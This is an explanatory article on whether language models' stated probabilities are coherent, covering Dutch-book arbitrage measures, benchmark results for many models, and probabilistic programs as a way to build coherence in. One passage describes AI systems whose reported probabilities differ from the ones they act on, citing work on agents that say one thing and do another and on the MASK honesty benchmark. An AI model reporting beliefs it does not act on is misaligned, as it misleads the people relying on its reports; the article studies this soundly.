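# Making AI probability judgments coherent: building coherence in versus repairing it afterwards

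## What does it mean for an AI's probabilities to be coherent?

Probabilities stated by a person or a machine are coherent when they all fit a single probability distribution over what may happen. The idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who tied rational belief to betting in the first half of the twentieth century. Coherence now matters in practice for AI because software acts on the probabilities that models produce, for instance by passing a case to a human when a probability crosses a threshold. Language models forecast elections and stock returns, and smaller models sort claims or customer messages by giving a probability for each possible label.

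An AI's probabilities can contradict each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forecasting AI that puts 60% on the Democratic Party winning the 2024 US presidential election and 60% on the Republican Party winning it. Either number could be right on its own, but they can't both be right because at most one party can win. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives a more ordinary example, in which a system assigns 0.7 to the statement that the evidence supports some claim and 0.6 to the negation of that statement. Software that accepts any statement above 0.5 would accept both.

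A *credence* is the probability a system assigns to a statement, and a *belief report* is the probability it states when asked. The two may differ, because the number a model prints need not match whatever drives its behaviour. The coherence that researchers test is a property of belief reports.

### Worlds and the coherent set

A *world* assigns true or false to every statement in a way that is consistent with their logical relations. For example, three statements about the election could be that the Democrat wins, that the Republican wins, and that one of those two wins. There are eight combinations of true and false, but only three are logically consistent. With 1 for true and 0 for false, these worlds are (1, 0, 1) if the Democrat wins, (0, 1, 1) if the Republican wins, and (0, 0, 0) if neither does.

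A *joint distribution* assigns a probability to every world, and these probabilities sum to one. All other probabilities follow by addition. If the three worlds get 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the answers to the three questions must be 0.50, 0.45 and 0.95. A set of stated probabilities is *coherent* if some joint distribution produces all of them, and the *coherent set* contains every coherent combination of answers. In the election example, the coherent set is a triangle inside a cube, with the three worlds at the triangle's corners. The 60/60 forecast lies outside this triangle whatever the answer to the third question. For ordinary unconditional probabilities, the coherent set is always a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape with a world at each corner.

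Which probabilities count as coherent depends on the *declared relations*, the logical links between questions (negation, exclusivity, implication) that a method is told about. Suppose someone declares that one of the two parties must win. That rules out a win by an outsider, so a forecaster who gave an outsider 5% now counts as incoherent. Kato (2026) warns in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* that when a relation is entered wrongly, as this one might be, a statistically valid test refutes the wrong thing.

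With conditional probabilities, the set of coherent answers is curved, so finding the nearest coherent answers is harder. The probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both A and B. Listed in that order, the answers (0.8, 0.8, 0.64) obey this rule, and so do (0.2, 0.2, 0.04). The point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5, 0.34), breaks it, because 0.5 times 0.5 is 0.25.

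### De Finetti's theorem

We can treat each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. An arbitrageur may buy or sell any ticket at the forecaster's price. The arbitrageur sells the 60/60 forecaster one ticket on each party and takes in 1.20. At most one ticket pays out, so the arbitrageur keeps at least 0.20 whoever wins. A set of bets that loses the forecaster money in every world is a *Dutch book*.

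Stated probabilities are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them, a theorem that traces back to de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937). If the probabilities come from a joint distribution, any set of bets priced at them has an average payoff of zero under that distribution, so the payoff cannot be positive in every world. Conversely, an incoherent forecast is a point outside the polytope of coherent forecasts. A plane separates the point from the polytope, and the plane's coefficients give the stakes for a set of bets that pays off in every world.

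The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) concludes from the "if and only if" in *Revealed Rationality* that if a model's answers pass a check for Dutch books, no other test of those same answers can show them to be incoherent. The check also doesn't require knowing what actually happened.

Philosophers still dispute what a Dutch book proves about rationality, since a forecaster can refuse to bet or may never meet a clever bookmaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* adds that a bookmaker who reversed the bets would give the incoherent forecaster a sure gain. These objections matter less when the bets are used only to measure incoherence. Nobody trades against a language model's stated probabilities, but the size of the hypothetical profit shows how inconsistent they are.

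### Measuring incoherence by arbitrage profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, compute that size as follows. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i is true in world j and 0 if it is false. The arbitrageur chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, positive to buy and negative to sell. The *arbitrage profit* is

**max over b of [ min over worlds j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.**

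The sum is the arbitrageur's net payoff in world j. The inner minimum is the payoff in the worst world, so the quantity is a guaranteed profit, and the cap on total stakes makes it a profit per unit staked. Finding it is a linear program that maximises a number t, subject to the payoff being at least t in each world. Standard software solves it quickly when the list of worlds is short.

The same number has a second meaning. It equals the largest single adjustment needed to reach the nearest coherent answers, where "nearest" means keeping that largest adjustment as small as possible:

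**min over joint distributions π of [ maxᵢ |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ| ],**

with (Mπ)ᵢ the probability that π gives to event i.

Suppose some coherent answers q lie within a distance d of the stated answers p on every question. The arbitrageur's average payoff under the joint distribution behind q is Σᵢ bᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ), which is at most d because no gap exceeds d and the stakes b total at most one. A guaranteed profit cannot exceed the average profit, so it is also at most d. When d is as small as possible, some set of bets guarantees a profit of exactly d. This follows from the minimax theorem of game theory, which lets us swap the maximum over bets and the minimum over coherent answers. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives the same proof and credits the equivalence to earlier work on measures of incoherence.

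Both readings give 0.10 for the 60/60 forecast. The arbitrageur stakes half a unit on each party and is guaranteed a profit of 0.10. The nearest coherent forecast is 50/50, which changes each probability by 0.10.

Andrews and Sarkar's own example uses stock returns. They divided the next day's return into four bins, measured in standard deviations of the previous 60 days, and put to a model all 14 events that those bins can express, apart from the impossible event and the certain one. In one particularly incoherent set of answers, three events clashed:

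| Event | Stated probability | Arbitrageur's bet | Nearest coherent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | buy 1/3 | 0.4111 |
| Return between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | buy 1/3 | 0.3944 |
| Return between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | sell 1/3 | 0.8056 |

The third event is the union of the first two, so its probability should be their sum, 0.7833. The arbitrageur buys tickets on the first two events and sells a ticket on the third. If the return lands in either bin, one purchased ticket pays 1/3 and the sold ticket costs 1/3. If it lands elsewhere, no ticket pays. The payouts cancel in both cases, so the arbitrageur keeps the difference in prices, (0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833)/3 = 0.0111 per unit staked. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 each and lowering the third by 0.0111 removes the contradiction, apart from rounding.

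The arbitrage profit depends on which events are on the list. Adding events can raise it but never lower it, so a low profit on a few questions is weak evidence of coherence on the questions left out. Longer lists also take more work to check, because the number of possible worlds grows quickly. Four bins a day give 256 worlds over four days, and twenty unrelated yes/no questions give more than a million. Dragonevskiy notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete, which in practice means that the work can grow very quickly as statements are added. An auditor can restrict the bets to a few statements at a time, which gives a lower bound on the true profit.

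Researchers also report other *residuals*, or measured sizes of an incoherence, which are not interchangeable. Li and colleagues report how far the probabilities of a statement and its negation are from summing to one. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, reports the gap in log-odds between a direct answer and one assembled from its parts. Paleka and colleagues imagine the arbitrageur trading against a logarithmic market maker, an automated trader that rewards a correction by the change in the logarithm of the probability, so a gap of the same size yields more profit near 0 or 1. For example, the pairs (0.50, 0.60) and (0.89, 0.01) for a statement and its negation both have sums that differ from one by 0.10, and both yield an arbitrage profit of 0.05. On the logarithmic measure, the first pair scores about 0.010 and the second about 0.057, because a stated 1% is a far stronger commitment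 than a stated 50%.

### Coherence apart from accuracy, calibration and honesty

A forecaster can be perfectly coherent and wrong. Andrews and Sarkar describe one who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. These probabilities all describe a single possible world, so no Dutch book exists, but the forecasts are useless. The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), where lower is better. Each of this forecaster's wrong forecasts scores 1, the worst possible.

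Cautious probabilities can be as uninformative as dogmatic ones. In *JevBench*, Feng (2026) tested 21 models on 50 laws of probability and choice, and their coherence scores ranged from 56.5 to 83.9 out of 100. A dummy model that ignored its input and spread probability evenly over the available answers scored 89.4, higher than every real model, even though its accuracy was at chance.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 80% of the events given a probability of 80% should happen. A forecaster can be calibrated without being coherent. In a weather version of Kato's counterexample, it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster always knows which days. The forecaster correctly answers 100% or 0% when asked whether it will rain, but always answers 50% when asked whether it will stay dry. Both sets of answers match the frequencies, yet the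 two probabilities add up to 150% on rainy days and 50% on dry ones. A forecaster can also be coherent but badly calibrated, for example by saying "90% rain, 10% dry" every day in that climate.

An AI's probability report is honest when it matches the AI's credence, the probability it actually holds. A medical model might report a 10% chance of disease and a 90% chance of no disease, but order tests and treatment as though the chance of disease were 60%. Its reports are coherent, but they don't match the probability it acts on. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this failure from an inaccurate belief held in good faith. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) makes the same distinction for plain statements, defining accuracy as the match between beliefs and the truth, and honesty as the match between statements and beliefs.

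Whether a language model has degrees of belief that it could report honestly is an open question. Smolin and Wilder (2026) test this empirically in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* by checking whether a single number inferred from some of a model's answers predicts its other answers and decisions. For the most capable models, the number predicts them well, so it is at least useful to describe these models as having beliefs.

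### Building coherence in, repairing it, or training for it

Designers can get coherent probabilities in two ways. *Coherence by construction* uses a design whose outputs cannot be incoherent over the questions it covers. One example is a *probabilistic program*, code that describes how events arise at random and that a user can condition on evidence and query. Another is a *constraint layer*, a final part of a neural network that can output only answers that satisfy given rules. *Repair* leaves the model unconstrained and adjusts its probabilities afterwards, often by *projection*, which replaces them with the nearest coherent probabilities under a chosen measure of distance.

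Training lies between the two because it makes incoherence rarer but doesn't rule it out. Andrews proposes using the linear program above as a training penalty, and Dragonevskiy trains models against an adversary that searches for profitable bets. Potash starts from the research organisation LawZero's Scientist AI, whose training objective penalises inconsistent probabilities among possible explanations of the data.

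### Within one answer and across separate queries

A guarantee of coherence covers only a particular set of questions, often a small one. When a model picks among options, it typically computes a score for each and divides by the total, so the probabilities for that question sum to one. This does not constrain its answers to other questions. Joy (2026) notes in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* that a model's probabilities can sum to one on every question and still disagree when the same decision is broken into steps. For example, a model might give "billing" a probability of 0.50 when it sorts a customer message into broad departments, but give the specific billing requests a total of 0.80 when it sorts the same message into specific requests.

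Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, returns probabilities instead of text. When asked which of three mutually exclusive labels applies, it returns three probabilities that sum to 1. But when Li and colleagues asked about each label in a separate yes/no question, the three probabilities summed to 1.14 on average.

Coherence across queries also requires a statement to get the same probability however the question is asked. Dragonevskiy calls this the law of one price, a term from economics. If a model gives a statement 0.55 in one format and 0.45 in another, an arbitrageur can sell at the first price, buy at the second, and gain 0.05 per unit staked whether or not the statement is true. The comparison is fair only if both questions provide the same information and mean the same thing. Joy points out that telling a model to assume a category changes both its instructions and its options,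 so some disagreement may reflect different interpretations of the task.

Different people normally ask an AI related questions in separate sessions that share no memory, so Andrews and Sarkar asked the model about each event in its own session. When they listed all 14 events in one query, the incoherence of their main test model, GPT-OSS-120B, fell almost to zero. To get that result across sessions, a designer has to carry information from one to the next, such as a stored joint distribution used to answer every query or a record of earlier answers for reconciling new ones.

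## How incoherent are current language models?

Current language models still contradict themselves when researchers ask related questions in separate sessions, but some do this much more than others. In a test of 15 models on simple forecasts of stock returns, the most coherent model's answers were on average about 0.2 percentage points from the nearest coherent answers, and the least coherent model's were about 20 points away.

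### Progress since the first tests

In 2023 the leading models often failed basic consistency checks. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
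|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation sum to one | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question leaves the answer unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts move in the only possible direction (a sprint record can't get slower) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The rows use different scales, so they are better for seeing progress between models than for judging which rule is hardest. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of only 0.04 reaches the threshold. Chance variation between answers explained less than 20% of the strong violations in the rewording test.

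Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked two GPT models and two LLaMA-2 models for probabilities involving 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B). Sums with as many added terms as subtracted ones came out near zero, while those with more added terms came out too high, as they do for people. A pull towards 50% would produce this pattern. Moving coherent answers a tenth of the way towards 50%, for example, would raise the sum above from zero to 0.05. The larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

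Newer models handle negation well when the prompt supplies the relevant facts. In Potash's tests of seven models from 2026, the probabilities of a claim and its negation, which should sum to one, typically came within 0.02 of that total. Li and colleagues cite an earlier comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 met the negation rule almost perfectly.

Models are still incoherent on vaguer questions. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) gave 16 models 60 everyday scenarios without statistics, such as a student preparing for an exam with some topics still unfamiliar, and asked separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure. The average sum of the two answers ranged from 92.3% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 116.6% (GLM-4.7-flash). When a scenario stated the base rate, every model repeated it and the discrepancy disappeared.

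Probabilities for success and failure that total more than 100% are better evidence of incoherence than of optimism. Cho and Koshiyama call such a total optimism, but their measure treats success and failure alike. It classes Claude Haiku 4.5 as optimistic, although in a pilot run the model's average probability was just under 50% for success and 56.4% for failure.

The size of the error also depends on how researchers obtain the probability. Li and colleagues tested 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, whose probabilities should sum to one. The decision model Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model run with its reasoning switched off, was off by 0.122 when it wrote out its probabilities and by 0.293 when the researchers instead read off the probability that its next word would be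 "yes". With the second method, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs, whereas it leaned towards accepting both when it wrote out its probabilities.

### Forecasts of stock returns

A negation test can't detect contradictions among other kinds of questions. Andrews and Sarkar therefore computed the arbitrage profit over a fixed list of events, which detects any contradiction among them. They drew 50 trading dates from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for 100 stock-days. Each prompt showed a stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company, and asked for the probability of one of the 14 next-day events described earlier. They collected 365,100 answers across all variants of the experiment.

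GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the lowest average profit, 0.0021 per unit staked. Its profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, 0.1994, and the other models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in between.

Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence but only 32 in accuracy. Someone who chose a model by its forecasting record could easily overlook a large difference in coherence.

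Incoherence grows when questions link several stocks or days. Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B the returns of two stocks and asked about each stock separately. They then added questions about 16 joint events, such as both stocks falling sharply on the same day. The added questions raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the total profit in the basic test.

Part of that rise might come from the longer list alone, so Andrews and Sarkar compared lists of equal length, each with four single events and four joint events. In the linked lists, the joint events together made up one of the single events, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. The other lists had no such link. The linked lists produced higher profits, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days, so the logical links add incoherence of their own.

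Forecasts further into the future were also less coherent. For questions about a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead, the average profit was between 0.0070 and 0.0080.

### Sensitivity to the prompt

Irrelevant remarks can raise incoherence about tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven short notes from the person requesting the forecast, and most of the notes made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one in which the person claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling of around 70%. Even notes about a morning coffee or a phone battery at 70% had a significant effect.

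A stray number can make answers incoherent by pulling them all towards it. If the 70% remark moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%, for example, the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to 1.04. That alone allows an arbitrage profit of 0.02, about ten times the level in the basic test. Some of the notes might reasonably change a forecast, since a person's optimism could reflect real information about the stock, but a reasonable change would still leave the 14 answers consistent with each other.

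Relevant information had mixed effects. Listing how often past returns had fallen in each bin made the answers more coherent, while adding a news headline about the company made them much less so. Telling the model to count the past returns in each bin and adjust from there also sharply increased incoherence, even though the counts are a coherent starting point.

Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time. The experiments on prompts and repetition used only this model, and averaging might help more with a model whose answers vary more.

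### Reasoning about a hidden cause

Potash tested whether models stay coherent when an answer depends on something they must infer. In one example, three news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The prompt includes the sources' track records but not which kind each source is.

Given this information, the correct probability that the *Vigoum Gazette*, one of the sources, is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the *Gazette* is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. By the law of total probability, the overall chance of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked the model for each of these probabilities in a separate call, then compared its direct answer for the overall chance with the value calculated from its other answers.

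The residual is the difference between the two in log-odds:

**r = logit(direct answer) − logit(assembled answer), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).**

If a model's component probabilities imply 0.307 but its direct answer is 0.35, the residual is about 0.20 in log-odds. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to roughly 2.5 percentage points. On this scale, moving from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as moving from 33% to 50%.

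Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts, which covered news sources, machine faults, battery tests and claims that combine several facts about invented people and companies. Some versions included every number needed for the calculation, while others used only words such as "usually", so the model had to choose its own numbers. In either case, a model's answers should agree with each other.

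### Rewording noise and persistent incoherence

A residual may come from unstable answers or from a lasting inconsistency. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate the two. Residuals of +0.4, 0 and −0.4 on the same item suggest noise because they average to zero, while residuals of +0.3, +0.4 and +0.5 suggest a lasting inconsistency.

For each item, Potash calculated the variance of the residual across the three wordings. The average of these variances over all items is the squared rewording noise. An average of three residuals still contains a third of that variance, so he subtracted it:

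**(persistent residual)² = average over items of (mean residual)² − (rewording noise)² / 3.**

A model that is noisy but otherwise coherent scores about zero on this measure. The results, in log-odds, were:

| Model | Average size of residual | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
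| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were close to coherent, with average differences of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points between their direct and assembled answers. The average differences for Gemini and GLM were equal, but more of Gemini's persisted across wordings. Averaging answers to several wordings of a question would therefore remove much of GLM's incoherence, but Gemini's answers would remain inconsistent.

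DeepSeek's persistent residual is larger than its average residual because the persistent measure squares the errors, which gives large errors more weight, and DeepSeek was almost exact on most items but far off on a few. The persistent estimates are based on only 57 items, so the intervals are wide and the ranking of neighbouring models is uncertain.

A fixed correction would not repair these models, because most of their persistent incoherence varied from item to item instead of going in one direction. GLM was the exception, but its persistent residual was small. The models' biases also differed in direction, since Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its assembled ones and Gemini's tended to be lower.

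### Where the failures concentrate

Models rarely failed when the task was a plain calculation. On the fully specified items about news sources and machine faults, no model's average residual exceeded 0.055. Vague wording alone also caused little trouble. Six of the seven models stayed at or below 0.11 on the verbal versions of the machine-fault items.

Residuals were largest when the wording was vague and the claim combined several linked facts. In these cases, the average residual rose to 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. The two best models also did worse than usual, with 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.23 for Claude Opus 5.5. Many real questions have this form, because people seldom give exact probabilities and conclusions often depend on several uncertain facts.

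Longer reasoning did not make the answers more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used the fewest reasoning tokens, the units of text that a model generates before it answers. Because the models differ in training and effort settings, Potash also compared the three wordings of the same item within each model. Answers to the wording that drew more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent.

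Whether a model reasons at all does matter. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they revise probabilities given new evidence, but that modern reasoning and the ability to run code improve the results drastically. They mainly compared the models' answers with a known correct answer, which a model can calculate. Many of Potash's hardest items required the model to choose its own starting numbers in separate sessions, and thinking longer in one session doesn't reveal the numbers it chose in another.

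### Exact coherence is rare, but the gaps are often small

A model's answers can break the rules of probability almost everywhere and still be close to a coherent set. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) examined 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They estimated each model's probabilities from its internal activity rather than asking for them. To do this, they used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict whether the model treats a statement as true, false or neither. For each pair of statements, they estimated the probability of each statement and of one given the other.

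At most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly coherent. Reaching the nearest coherent probabilities typically meant changing each probability by 1.5 percentage points for statements about the locations of cities, 5.2 for medical treatments and 6.2 for word definitions. These are root-mean-square changes, so they are not directly comparable with arbitrage profits. Errors in the probes can create incoherence that isn't in the model. All 12 models date from 2024 or early 2025.

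Small errors still matter when software acts on whether a probability crosses a threshold. Jev's average error on negation was only 0.064, but Li and colleagues found that Jev gave both a statement and its negation more than 50% in 31 of 480 pairs. Most of these cases occurred when Jev was unsure. Its average error was 0.142 when its answer to the original statement was between 30% and 70%, compared with 0.018 when that answer was within ten points of 0% or 100%.

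### Rare conjunction errors and common monotonicity errors

Recent models rarely break the conjunction rule, under which A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. Cho and Koshiyama found violations in 0% to 10% of cases across five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large. The same models did much worse when the evidence changed in steps. Their estimates of the probability of success should have risen each time a scenario became more favourable, but the estimates moved in the wrong direction in 28% to 33% of the steps tested in English. In other languages the rate reached 47%.

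The conjunction test is stricter than the evidence test because the conjunction rule follows from logic alone. The evidence test relies on its designers' judgment that each new detail is favourable, so a model that treats a detail as unfavourable might have a coherent reason for lowering its estimate.

If one statement logically implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Tests of this rule also find violations, called monotonicity errors, at rates that depend on the model and the method. Li and colleagues found that Jev broke the rule by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks, and Qwen's next-word probabilities broke it by that much in 14.5%.

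Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested an older Qwen reasoning model on two-step questions, such as who founded the company that made a particular film. They then supplied the company's name and asked only who founded it, which should be easier. They measured the model's confidence by sampling 16 answers and counting how many agreed. Confidence was lower on the easier question 31% of the time.

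When the model instead stated its confidence as a number, the violation rate was only 4.9%. But the model reported near-certainty on almost everything, which left little room for one number to exceed another. Agreement among sampled answers is an imperfect measure too, because it may not match the probability the model assigns to being right.

Low error rates on conjunctions may also partly reflect models' familiarity with a famous test. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge a person more likely to have a certain job and belong to an activist group than to have the job at all. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave Jev the original task and an edited version with the same logic. Jev answered correctly in all 500 trials of the original and incorrectly in all 500 trials of the edited version, where it gave the correct answer an average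 probability below 3%.

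## Do probabilistic programs give coherent and accurate answers?

A probabilistic program gives coherent answers to every question its variables cover, if the answers all come from the same run. The answers' accuracy depends on whether the program describes the situation correctly, and language models often write programs that don't. In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had nine language models write such programs. Depending on the model, 15% to 47% of the programs that ran were statistically wrong.

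### One program, one joint distribution

To answer questions with a probabilistic program, a language model writes its assumptions as code. General-purpose software called an *inference engine* then works out what those assumptions imply, given the evidence. The system reads every answer from the resulting joint distribution.

Suppose a news source may be careful or careless, and we want to know whether its report is true. A language model might write this program, in which `flip(p)` comes out true with probability p:

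```
careful = flip(0.6)
report_true = flip(0.9) if careful else flip(0.2)
```

These two lines fix the probability of all four worlds:

| World | Probability |
|---|---|
| Careful source, true report | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| Careful source, false report | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| Careless source, true report | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| Careless source, false report | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |

The report is true with probability 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. If we learn that it is true, the engine discards the two worlds in which it is false and rescales the probabilities of the others to sum to one. The probability that the source is careful is then 0.54/0.62 = 0.87. A language model answering directly could give 0.62 for the first probability and 0.75 for the second, but this program can only give 0.62 and 0.87.

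The example is also a small *Bayesian network*, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Probabilistic programs can express any Bayesian network and many other models. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) gives the example of models nested inside each other, which are useful for describing how one person reasons about another's reasoning.

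The guarantee of coherence covers only questions about the program's variables. The program above has no variable for whether someone bribed the source, so a language model would have to write a new program to answer that question, and the new program's answers might be inconsistent with the old one's.

### Shared and separate samples

An engine can list every world only when the program is small. For larger programs, it usually runs the code many times and collects *samples*, each of which is one complete world. To account for evidence, it discards samples that contradict the evidence or weights each sample by how probable the evidence is in that world. The probability of a statement is the share of the total weight on samples where it is true.

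Answers from one shared set of samples are always coherent, even when they are inaccurate. The set assigns a weight to each world, so it is a joint distribution. Ten runs of the program above might produce five careful sources with true reports, one careful source with a false report, one careless source with a true report and three careless sources with false reports. The probability of a true report is then 0.60, and the probability of a careful source given a true report is 5/6, or 0.83. Both differ from the exact answers, but no Dutch book exists against them.

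Answers from separate runs can contradict each other because each run draws different samples. With 1,000 samples, the estimated probability that the report is true has a standard error of about 0.015. If one run estimates this probability and another estimates the probability that the report is false, the two answers typically sum to about 0.02 more or less than one. This gap is similar to the negation errors Potash found in recent language models. Drawing 100 times as many samples would cut the gap to about 0.002, but reusing one set of samples for both answers removes it.

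Reusing a saved program or set of samples also keeps separate sessions consistent. For this reason, Filbry and colleagues recommend that AI systems for science keep an explicit record of their beliefs. In their forecasting tests across separate conversations, violation rates exceeded 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke the rules in 10% of scenarios, and Gemma-4-31B's did so in one of 30.

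### Tests of programs written by language models

*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents a "model synthesis architecture", a system that writes a new program for each situation. A language model first translates the observations and questions into code with placeholders, such as a term for an athlete's strength that is not yet defined. Next, it writes relevant background knowledge in plain language, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists which variables depend on which. It then writes the program that defines the placeholders. The system scores several candidates at the earlier stages but accepts the first complete program that runs.

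Wong and colleagues tested the system on short stories about tug-of-war, canoe races and biathlons. Each story came with eight related questions about the athletes' strength, their effort or shooting accuracy in particular matches, and the results of future matches. The programs' average answers generally matched those of human participants about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half.

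The programs usually matched people better than the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B, did when it answered directly or reasoned in words. Their advantage was largest when other participants had added unexpected details, such as an injury or an energy drink. In the biathlon stories, the programs and the model's own answers matched people about equally well.

The comparison measured agreement with people and couldn't test accuracy, because these fictional stories had no real outcomes. It also used a 2024 language model without modern reasoning training. Wong and colleagues expect leading reasoning models to be better at both answering directly and writing programs, so the size of the programs' advantage today is uncertain.

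In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) extended the method to almost 15,000 invented scenarios about sport, healthcare and other subjects. As a check, they wrote new programs in a different programming language for some of the original scenarios. The answers agreed closely with those of the original programs, which is encouraging. But the new system's main steps come from the old one, so the two may share mistakes.

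Zhang and colleagues mainly used the programs' answers to train smaller models. They also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's direct answers were further from the programs' answers than the much smaller Llama-3-8B's were. This is weak evidence against Gemini, because the programs' answers may be wrong.

Accuracy is easier to judge when a problem specifies every probability, because a program can then calculate the exact answer. BLInD and QUITE, two benchmarks from 2024, posed word problems of this kind. Filbry and colleagues made the task harder with ProteinWorld, in which a model has to identify a fictional protein from experimental results. The prompt gives the initial probability of each of eight protein classes and states exactly how the classes affect the results.

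Running code greatly improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the hardest version of ProteinWorld, where no formula gives the answer and a model has to simulate. Without code, the model set up the problem correctly and recognised that the calculation was intractable, but then made up the output of a simulation or used too crude an approximation. With Python, it wrote a working simulation, its error fell close to zero, and it identified proteins as well as an ideal Bayesian reasoner did. Filbry and colleagues ran this comparison on only one model. The prompt also supplied the structure and all the numbers, so the result is good evidence that a model can calculate with code but little evidence about whether it can choose the right assumptions.

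### Bayesian networks built by language models

With a Bayesian network, a language model can make rough judgments about parts of a question, and a calculation combines them into the final probability. *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied this to choices between two outcomes, such as whether to build a charging station at a given location. A language model lists factors that could affect the choice, such as accessibility, and the possible values of each. It then rates 128 random combinations of these values on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". BIRD converts these ratings to numbers and uses them to fit a probability for each factor value. For a particular location, the language model decides which factor values the description implies, and the network calculates the answer.

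Feng and colleagues tested BIRD on 350 pairs of conditions, where both conditions in a pair favoured the same outcome. Human judges had decided which condition favoured it more, or whether the two were equal. BIRD assessed each condition separately, so its probabilities had to be precise enough to put the two in the right order. It scored about 0.59 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Language models that gave probabilities directly scored between 0.23 and 0.31, below the 0.33 expected from random guessing.

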